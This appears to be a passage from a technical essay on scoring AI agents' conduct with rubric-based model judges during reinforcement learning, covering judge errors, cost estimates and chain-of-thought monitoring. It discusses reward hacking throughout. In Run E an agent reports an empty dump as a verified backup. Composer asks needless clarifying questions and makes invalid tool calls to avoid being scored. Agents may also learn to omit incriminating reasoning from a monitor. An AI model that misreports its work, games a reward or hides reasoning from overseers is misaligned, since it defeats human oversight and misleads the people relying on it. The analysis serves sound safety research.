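| Change in overall quality (1–7 scale) | −2.26 | −0.95 | −1.65 | −0.31 |

New credit means points for criteria that the training judge accepted at one checkpoint but not 25 updates earlier. A criterion counts as rejected only if all three panel members reject it, so the true error rates may be higher. For the last row, judges compared the trained model with the original without seeing a rubric.

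In both fields, the weak judge's own score was at or near its highest when training ended. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by update 250, then fell to 0.36 by update 450. The same run's score on HealthBench, which another model graded, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by update 200, then fell to 0.277 by update 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The run with the strong judge reached 0.319 on HealthBench and ended at 0.316. A developer who watched only the training score would have had no reason to stop the weak judge's run early.

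Larger models did not solve the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models. The panel gave these models higher scores, but the share of new credit that the panel rejected again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The researchers ran each setup only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The wrongly credited criteria fall into three groups of similar size: requirements that were only partly met, claims that the judge only inferred, and answers that the judge matched too loosely. The discussion of how to word criteria covered the first two. In the third group, which made up 29.4% of cases, the judge usually accepted the right topic in place of the required claim. A judge of conduct could similarly credit an agent with making a backup when the agent had only listed the existing backup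 files. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, but in almost the same proportions.

### Rubrics that leave out faults

A judge can also apply the rubric correctly and still reward worse work. After the medical run with the strong judge, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. They rated the trained model higher for completeness (+1.07 points) but lower for factual correctness (−0.85), relevance (−1.10) and conciseness (−2.91).

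Mahmoud and colleagues think the content of the rubrics is partly responsible. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on criteria that rewarded it for avoiding faults. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for the second. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. This evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not train on rubrics with a different balance.

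The clean-up rubric is better balanced, with 6 of its 16 points for avoiding faults. But neither of the two faults it lists covers an agent that leaves a dozen copies of customer data on a shared disk, or locks the accounts table for an hour while it checks a backup. It is easier to list the precautions an agent should take than all the ways it could take them badly.

### An empty backup and a needless question

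In Run E, another run of the database clean-up, the agent counts and reads the matching accounts, and later deletes them with the correct filter inside a transaction. Before the deletion, it writes an empty dump file but reports that the backup is verified. It also asks the user to confirm a request that was already clear, and it never tests the deletion on a copy.

A careful judge gives the run 3 points for inspection, 2 for limited scope and 4 for staying within the request, for a total of 9/16. A judge that accepts the dump as a verified backup gives it 12/16.

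Run F is the same except that the agent makes no dump and asks no question. It scores 11/16 with either judge. The table shows the scores and GRPO advantages if Runs E and F form a group with the original careful and careless runs:

| Run | Careful judge | Judge that accepts the empty dump |
|---|---|---|
| A (all precautions) | 16/16 (+1.51) | 16/16 (+1.33) |
| F (no backup, no question) | 11/16 (+0.14) | 11/16 (−0.07) |
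| E (empty backup, needless question) | 9/16 (−0.41) | 12/16 (+0.21) |
| B (no precautions) | 6/16 (−1.24) | 6/16 (−1.47) |

The mistake reverses the order of Runs E and F, so training favours a false backup over an honest omission. This can happen without the agent planning any deception. A dump command might fail for lack of permission and leave an empty file behind. If the judge credits that file as a backup, GRPO makes the same sequence of actions more likely.

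Training would probably affect the two faults in Run E differently. The needless question loses 2 points with either judge, so training should gradually remove it. Without the question, the run would score 14/16 from the mistaken judge, the same as a run with a real, verified backup but no test on a copy. The conduct score would give the agent no reason to prefer the real backup, and any reward for speed would favour the empty file.

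### Composer's clarifying questions

With a different reward, an agent can score higher by asking needless questions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe such a case in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its own coding model, Composer. It bases the rewards on real users' reactions and can release an updated model as often as every five hours.

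Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous and to avoid unwanted edits. But a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, and Jackson and colleagues say that editing rates would have fallen "precipitously" if nobody had intervened. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward to stabilise the behaviour.

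Cursor does not give the size of the fall or explain what it changed in the reward. It does report results from a comparison with live users for an earlier version, Composer 1.5. The share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. These figures concern the whole training method, so they do not show how well the fix worked. In March, the website AI Beat (2026) pointed out that the behaviour arose in a production system with real users rather than in a laboratory with a contrived reward.

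A short calculation shows why a reward for caution needs a cost for needless caution. Suppose the agent has misread the request with probability p. If it acts, it loses L points when it was wrong, or pL on average. If it asks first, it loses c points only when the question was needless, which here means that its reading was right. Asking is the better choice when

$$pL > (1-p)\,c \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{c+L}$$

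If the reward does not penalize needless questions, the threshold is zero, so the agent does best by asking before every action unless it is completely certain. Making the agent more competent does not fix this, because p gets smaller but rarely reaches zero. Cursor's reward may have had a flaw of this kind.

The clean-up rubric deducts 2 points for a needless question and 4 for acting outside the request. By the same calculation, the agent should ask only if the chance of a misreading is more than one in three. That threshold may be reasonable for a scratch copy, but it is far too high for permanently deleting customer data. For the agent to ask when the chance is one in 50, the larger penalty would have to be 49 times the smaller one. The developer therefore has to set the two penalties together, in a ratio that depends on how much damage a mistake could do.

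The same reasoning supports the penalty for unnecessary precautions in the scratch-file rubric.

### Checking facts with a program

The most direct defence against Run E is to have a program restore the dump and compare the result with a copy of the table that the developer saved before the run. An empty file then gets no reward, whatever the agent reports.

If the developer splits the criterion into 1 point for making a dump and 2 for a successful restore, the first point must also depend on the dump's contents. Otherwise an agent that writes an empty file and asks no question would score 12/16, still more than the 11/16 for the honest omission.

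*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* applies this idea to questions about images. When a criterion has a definite answer, a language model copies the relevant value out of the response and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model cannot see the correct value, so it cannot copy that by mistake. A model judge assesses the remaining criteria without seeing the image, because it might otherwise work out the answer itself and credit the response with it.

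The researchers tested their scorer on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 bad ones. Some of the bad responses discussed the problem without giving a final answer, some were plausible but wrong, and some came from deliberate attempts to fool the scorer. The table shows how often the scorer gave undeserved credit for them:

| Scorer | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Undeserved credit: no final answer | Undeserved credit: plausible but wrong | Undeserved credit: attempts to fool it |
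|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Correct values visible to the model | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program check | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

The scorer without a program check looked slightly better than the full method on ordinary responses, and its weakness showed only on the bad ones. A developer should therefore test a conduct judge on runs built to fool it, such as Run E, as well as on recorded runs. The full method reduces the problem but still gave undeserved credit in 18% of the deliberate attempts to fool it.

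Training with the full method raised Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's average score on 15 benchmarks from 73.5 to as high as 78.2. But training on final answers alone raised it to between 76.4 and 77.4, so the rubric added only 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data. The researchers used the same benchmarks to pick the best checkpoint for each method, so both methods' scores are probably a little too high. None of the benchmarks involved an agent that could damage anything.

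Their results also suggest limiting the information that the judge has and the agent lacks. In the clean-up, a judge that can see the list of 212 test accounts might assume that the agent deleted exactly those. A safer design would have the judge report which accounts the agent deleted and a program compare them with the list. The judge still needs background facts, such as whether the database is live, to answer questions that a program cannot settle.

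Agents can also learn to avoid being scored. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, and its Composer model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as negative examples. An agent trained against a conduct judge could learn to produce logs so long or badly formatted that the judge returns no valid verdict. Those runs should get a low score or go to a person.

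### Varied tasks and tasks where precautions are waste

A program can check that a backup works, but not whether the agent has learned when to make one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. Because the coin was always at the right end of the level, the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Similarly, if every training task involves the same kind of database, an agent may learn to type one dump command without learning to protect data.

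The developer can vary the type of system, the tools and where the danger lies, so that an agent that has only memorised a command loses points. In some tasks, the usual backup command should fail or the disk should be full. In others, the obvious place for the backup should be inside the folder the agent is about to delete.

Tasks where a precaution is wasteful can be paired with tasks where it is necessary. For example, the request and the table name could be the same in both, but one table holds live customer data and the other is a copy that anyone can recreate. Suppose each task has a group of four runs with a backup and four without, and nothing else differs. Runs with a backup get an advantage of +1 on the live table and −1 on the copy. An agent that always or never makes a backup averages an advantage of zero across the two tasks. To get a positive advantage on both, it has to find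 out which table it is working on.

This works only if the agent can discover the difference, for example by reading the server's name or a note in the project's files. Otherwise, the pair rewards guessing.

### A second judge outside the reward

The panel in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment also shows how a developer could detect a problem during training. A second judge, preferably from a different model family, rescores a sample of runs at regular checkpoints, but its scores never affect the reward. The developer tracks the share of newly awarded credit that the second judge rejects. To detect a rise in that share from 20% to 30% at two standard errors, the second judge has to recheck about 150 newly credited criteria at each of the two checkpoints being compared.

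A second judge will miss some errors because judges tend to fail in similar ways. The weak and strong judges made the same types of mistake in almost the same proportions, and the panel may share some of them. If the developer rewrites the rubric every time the second judge objects, the agent will gradually adapt to that judge too. Engineers can provide a more independent check by labelling a small set of runs that nobody uses to adjust the training.

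Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no other judge. They put the rubric in the trained model's own prompt, let it write answers o, and calculate how likely the model would have been to write those same answers without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of }\big[\ell_{\text{without rubric}}(o) - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}(o)\big]$$

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. Δ is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model's behaviour without the rubric becomes more like its behaviour with it. In all four main runs, the correlation between Δ and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. The two peaked within 100 updates of each other, whereas the weak judge's score did not indicate when to stop training.

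The method relies on the model doing good work when it can see the rubric. This was true of the medical answers, where the panel scored the untrained model 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. But a medical rubric lists many of the facts that a good answer needs, while a conduct rubric provides less of the answer. An agent that reads "made a verified backup" in its prompt might still write an empty file and claim to have tested it, and a rising Δ would then be falsely reassuring.

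### Whether the judge should read private reasoning

The commands in a trajectory do not always show why the agent ran them. One agent may count the matching rows to check whether its filter is correct, while another counts them because it has learned that a count earns 3 points, and ignores the result. If the count is right, the two runs can contain the same commands and outputs. The difference may appear only in the agent's chain of thought, the private reasoning it writes before it acts.

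The main argument for showing an agent's reasoning to a judge is that it can help the judge detect misbehaviour. In OpenAI's experiments on coding tasks, a monitor that could see an agent's reasoning as well as its actions and final outputs was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) suggests that reasoning can be so informative because it may contain things that training explicitly penalises in the output, such as an intention to misbehave.

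That advantage can disappear once the reasoning affects the reward. Suppose the judge deducts points when the agent writes that it is counting the rows only for the grader. The agent can recover those points by using the count or by leaving out the sentence. The second change may well be easier to learn, and it looks the same to the judge. If the agent learns to omit the sentence, its conduct score improves without any improvement in its conduct, and developers can no longer discover this by reading its reasoning.

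OpenAI's stated practice is to hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, this is one of the guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026. The document sets out early guidelines on the evidence that developers should have before they continue a frontier reinforcement-learning run. In the pairwise experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, GPT-4o read the agents' reasoning when it chose the better run.

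Companies that want to keep the two apart have also failed. OpenAI, for example, disclosed in May 2026 that it had accidentally graded reasoning. The reviewer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused him.

Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites Anthropic's report that a technical error exposed about 8% of Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed far fewer episodes in Opus 4.6's training. A developer who adds a conduct judge therefore needs to check automatically what the judge receives, since a policy alone may not keep the reasoning out.

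GRPO reinforces every token of a high-scoring run, including those the judge didn't read, so training still affects reasoning hidden from the judge. Hiding the reasoning does let the developer avoid directly rewarding reasoning that sounds careful.

The evidence on how much ordinary training affects monitoring has become less reassuring. In earlier work, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the scale it then used did not appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning, which could make it easier for the model to leave out something incriminating. The researchers call their measures imperfect proxies but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they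 become more intelligent.

Some researchers think that developers can train reasoning directly without causing this problem. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards reasoning C for being informative about the model's own output Y. They measure this by mutual information, which is the reduction in uncertainty about Y from knowing C:

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

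For example, if an agent makes a backup in half of its runs, the uncertainty H(Y) about whether it will do so is 1 bit. If the agent always states its choice correctly in its reasoning, the mutual information between the reasoning and the choice is also 1 bit. If it writes "I will be careful" every time, the mutual information is 0 bits. This training uses no monitor, so the agent gains nothing by sounding harmless.

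Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor, and report that monitoring improved for all three. But their reward encourages openness, not care. An agent that writes that it will skip a backup and then does so can score as well as one that writes that it will make a backup and makes it. The method could therefore support a conduct reward but not replace one.

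A more cautious option is to use reasoning only for audits. The conduct judge scores commands, outputs and changes to the system, and a separate monitor reads the reasoning in a sample of runs without affecting their rewards. If the monitor finds agents writing about what the grader will look for, the developer can repair the rubric or add new tasks. If the developer keeps only the models whose reasoning looks good, this still puts some pressure on the reasoning, but only through a few decisions, whereas a reward would apply pressure in every training run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company evaluates how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour both during training and before deployment. These evaluations could show whether the reasoning is still useful for audits.

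## What it costs to grade conduct during training

A conduct judge has to read long records, so its cost depends mainly on how much text it reads. Suppose each training update uses 32 tasks with eight runs of each. That makes 256 trajectories per update and 128,000 over 500 updates. If a trajectory averages 60,000 tokens, the judge reads

$$32 \times 8 \times 500 \times 60{,}000 = 7.68 \text{ billion tokens}$$

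The length is an assumption, but a plausible one, since the coding runs that Peng and colleagues studied averaged 49,400 tokens.

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens, and OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Sol. At that price, having the judge read every run once costs $15,360. Having it also write 1,000 tokens per run, at $10 per million, adds $1,280.

Checking ten criteria in ten separate calls costs ten times as much if the developer pays the full price for the trajectory each time. Both companies offer caching, which stores the text of one call so that later calls can reuse it cheaply. With Sonnet 5.5, the first call costs $2.50 per million tokens and each later one $0.10, so ten calls about one trajectory cost

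$$\frac{60{,}000 \times (2.50 + 9 \times 0.10)}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.20 \text{ dollars}$$

compared with $0.12 for a single call. The table applies list prices from autumn 2026 to the whole training run, counting input only.

| Judge | Price per million input tokens | One call per run | Ten calls, no caching | Ten calls with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $768 | $7,680 | $1,651 |
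| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $15,360 | $153,600 | $26,112 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $15,360 | $153,600 | $33,024 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $30,720 | $307,200 | $52,224 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $76,800 | $768,000 | $165,120 |

Estimating the cost from the average run length can understate it, because Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. If a fifth of the runs have 150,000 tokens and the rest have 37,500, the average is still 60,000, but the Haiku bill triples to $2,304.

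Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that can wait. GRPO can't update the agent until the scores arrive, so this discount is more useful for audits. Having Opus 5.5 rescore 5% of the runs in batches, without using those scores in the reward, would cost another $768.

### Compared with people and with the runs themselves

If people spent ten minutes on each trajectory, grading all 128,000 would take about 21,300 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work for one person. At an assumed $50 an hour, that would cost over $1 million. Ten minutes is optimistic, because 60,000 tokens of ordinary English is roughly 45,000 words, which takes about three hours to read. People can therefore grade a few hundred runs to check a judge, but they can't replace it.

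The cost of generating the runs is a more useful comparison. Suppose the agent takes 30 turns and writes 15,000 of the 60,000 tokens, with tool outputs and instructions making up the rest. At Sonnet 5.5's prices, writing costs $0.15, storing the text in the cache costs $0.15, and rereading an average of 30,000 tokens at every turn costs $0.09. That comes to $0.39 per run, or about $50,000 for the whole training run. A judge with the same token prices adds about a third to that cost, including the judge's written output. With ten uncached calls per run, judging would cost about three times as much as generating the runs.

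Outcome-only reward needed 80,000 careless runs to detect one rare harm. Generating those runs at $0.39 each would cost $31,200, nearly twice the cost of using the judge.

For a small agent trained on the developer's own machines, the judge can cost more than the GPU time. *RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent on 32 questions per update, with eight trajectories per question. The main training run took 10,368 hours on H100 GPUs, which would cost about $21,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Over 1,400 updates, the agent produced about 358,000 trajectories. If each had 60,000 tokens, judging them at $2 per million tokens would cost about $43,000.

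### How much training time judging takes

Published figures for the judge's share of training time vary widely because the experiments differ in what they judge and how often. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a small model learns to suggest ideas to a larger one, which then writes 1,024 answers per problem, and a judge checks every answer. A typical update takes 413 seconds, including about 300 seconds for writing the answers and about 85 seconds, or 21%, for judging them.

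The judge's share was higher for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured 18.3 seconds of overhead in an average interaction round of 58.5 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the judge. *EvoRubrics* (2026), which trains a rubric writer alongside the model, quadruples the number of judge calls. Its training took 78% longer, mostly because of those calls.

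Checks run by a program take almost no time. In the first reinforcement stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), calculating the rewards took about 11 seconds over 150 updates, or roughly 0.1% of the smaller model's training time. None of these experiments scored careful conduct, so they give only a rough idea of the delay a conduct judge would cause.

### Ways to reduce the bill

A program can verify a backup with very little compute, as the programs in *RUBAS* did for tool calls. But this saves few tokens if the judge still has to read the whole trajectory to answer one remaining question. Letting the judge skip entire runs saves more. If a hard floor gives no reward without a working backup, and 40% of runs lack one, the judge can skip that 40%, but the developer then doesn't learn what else went wrong in those runs.

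Auto mode's two-stage judge saves output tokens, but these make up only 8% of the cost in this budget. Saving much more requires a cheaper model for the first stage. Suppose Haiku 5.5 reads every run and Sonnet 5.5 rereads the ones it flags. Reading costs $8,448 if Haiku flags half of the runs and $2,304 if it flags a tenth, so the saving grows as the agent becomes more careful. However, Sonnet never reads the careless runs that Haiku fails to flag.

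**One call for all criteria.** Li and colleagues used one judge call to score all four stages of a run (planning, research, review and answer). They estimate that their judging cost 60–70% less than in DR Tulu, an earlier system that scored only the final answer but made a separate call for each criterion. But Peng and colleagues found that a judge is less accurate when it checks several criteria at once. Caching makes separate calls affordable, so the developer can keep them for the criteria where mistakes matter most.

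Caching the text that judge calls share need not change what the judge reads, but that text has to come first in each prompt. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a medical model, puts the instructions and the dialogue first in every judge prompt and the criterion last, so all calls about one dialogue begin with the same text. A conduct judge's prompts would need to put the trajectory before the criterion, and the first call would have to cache the trajectory before the others start.

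A judge can work from a shorter record of each run. Wan and colleagues' judge first turns each step into a few lines of text, then looks up individual screenshots when it needs more detail. In a conduct judge, Haiku 5.5 could condense each run to 6,000 tokens for Sonnet 5.5 to assess, at a combined input cost of about $2,300. But the summary might omit the detail that mattered, such as which folder `$HOME` referred to when the agent deleted it.

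**Grading a sample.** Scoring conduct on a quarter of the tasks reduces the bill to $3,840 but doubles the standard error of the conduct signal. The judge should grade all eight runs of each sampled task, because GRPO compares runs of the same task with one another. On ungraded tasks, any reward for speed favours careless runs, as with planted hazards. With three ungraded tasks for every graded one, training would favour carelessness overall unless the developer removed the speed reward from the ungraded tasks.

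### Smaller judges inside the training loop

Bhattarai and colleagues reduced the compute needed for judging by using different models to write and apply the rubrics. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the questions and rubrics once, before training. The much smaller GPT-OSS-20B then scored 2,048 answers per update, 32 for each of 64 questions. Even with 32 judge processes running in parallel, scoring took up most of the training time.

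On new questions, the model's rubric score rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. GPT-OSS-20B also did this scoring, so part of the gain could come from answers that suit that judge. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, which does not use the judge, rose from 24.2% to 32.3% in a single training run. Bhattarai and colleagues had not yet compared the judge's scores with scores from people or another judge. They advise against the method when the cost of judging matters more than the other considerations in training.

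A detailed rubric can make up for some of a small judge's weakness. Gunjal and colleagues tested judges of several sizes on pairs of medical answers, one that practitioners had approved and one with deliberate flaws. Rubrics helped every judge pick the better answer, and the smallest judges improved most. But a conduct judge also has to find the relevant evidence in a long record.

A developer can also train a small model to imitate a more expensive judge. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter checker on the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter model, and the checker marks all criteria in one pass. Wan and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter judge on examples produced by larger models and tested it on 278 screen-control tasks with human labels:

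| Judge | F1, whole runs | Share of wrong steps found | Share of flagged steps that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large models in Wan and colleagues' system | 74.9% | 43.0% | 48.7% |
| Trained 9-billion-parameter judge | 74.2% | 33.1% | 44.5% |

Wan and colleagues' small judge was almost as good as an agent built on GPT-5.5 at deciding whether a run had succeeded, but it found only a third of the wrong steps. The GPT-5.5 agent reached an F1 score of 77.9% on whole runs and cost roughly a hundred times as much. Training with the small judge led to a test success rate 3.3 points higher on average than training with the benchmark's own scripts. The weaker result on individual steps matters more for grading conduct, because a single bad command can be all that is wrong with a run. A small judge may also learn its teacher's mistakes, so the developer should compare it with both the teacher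 and human labels.

Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, recommend keeping a large judge out of the training loop. Their library, AgentTune, includes a model judge, but they intend it mainly for evaluation reports on held-out tasks. They argue that calling an outside model for every run in GRPO causes a long delay for "a small signal gain". For training, they instead offer a small text classifier that scores the prompt and the agent's output.

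This makes sense when a program can already check the result. In their main experiment, an agent searched legal contracts for answers that a script could compare with the correct ones, and GRPO raised exact matches from 60% to 69%. A judge of answer quality might have added little there. But in the database clean-up, the judge may supply the only difference in reward between careful and careless runs. A compact classifier may also be unable to read a 60,000-token trajectory.

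AgentTune's judge can also rank all the runs of a task in one prompt. For eight runs of 60,000 tokens each, that prompt would have 480,000 tokens, so ranking uses as many input tokens as grading each run separately. The ranking can't include ties, so equally careful runs would get different rewards.

### Delay, rubric writing and needless precautions

Waiting for the judge costs money because the training processors sit idle. Suppose each call takes 30 seconds. If the judge handles all 256 runs in an update at once, training pauses for a total of about four hours over 500 updates. If it handles only 32 at a time, the total is about 33 hours. With 64 processors at $2 an hour each, the longer wait costs about $4,300, and the project finishes more than a day later.

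Much of this waiting is avoidable. *Baichuan-M3* starts judging each answer as soon as it is complete and does other training calculations in the meantime. Wan and colleagues process each step while the agent is still working, which reduced their overhead from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, a few very long answers took most of the time in the larger model's second stage. When runs vary that much in length, the judge can score the short ones while the long ones finish.

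Rubrics for individual tasks may cost more than judging. If no task repeats, the budget above needs 16,000 rubrics. Generating them with a model would cost only $320 at Sonnet 5.5's prices, assuming 5,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens for each. But if an engineer spends 15 minutes checking each rubric, the checking takes 4,000 hours and costs $200,000 at $50 an hour. Using every task eight times reduces the cost of checking to $25,000, which is still more than the judge's bill. Engineers could save more time by checking one rubric for each type of system, provided that it includes the conditions under which each precaution applies.

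Developers can also build rubrics from past runs. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), which predicts the final reward of coding agents before they finish, gives the one-time cost as

$$C = k\,C_{\text{roll}} + m\,k\,C_{\text{judge}}$$

where k is the number of past runs, m is the number of passes to write and refine the rubrics, and the other two terms are the costs of one run and one pass over it. With 1,000 runs at $0.39, three passes and $0.13 per pass, the total is $780. If the runs already exist, only the $390 for the passes remains.

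Needless precautions keep costing money after training ends. If the agent learns to make a backup that adds 10,000 tokens to a task, including 2,500 it writes itself, each backup costs about $0.05 at Sonnet 5.5's prices. Over a million tasks that didn't need the backup, that comes to $50,000, about three times the judge's total bill. If each backup also takes one minute, users wait almost 17,000 hours in total. A cheap judge that rewards too many backups can therefore cost more overall than an expensive one that doesn't reward unnecessary ones.
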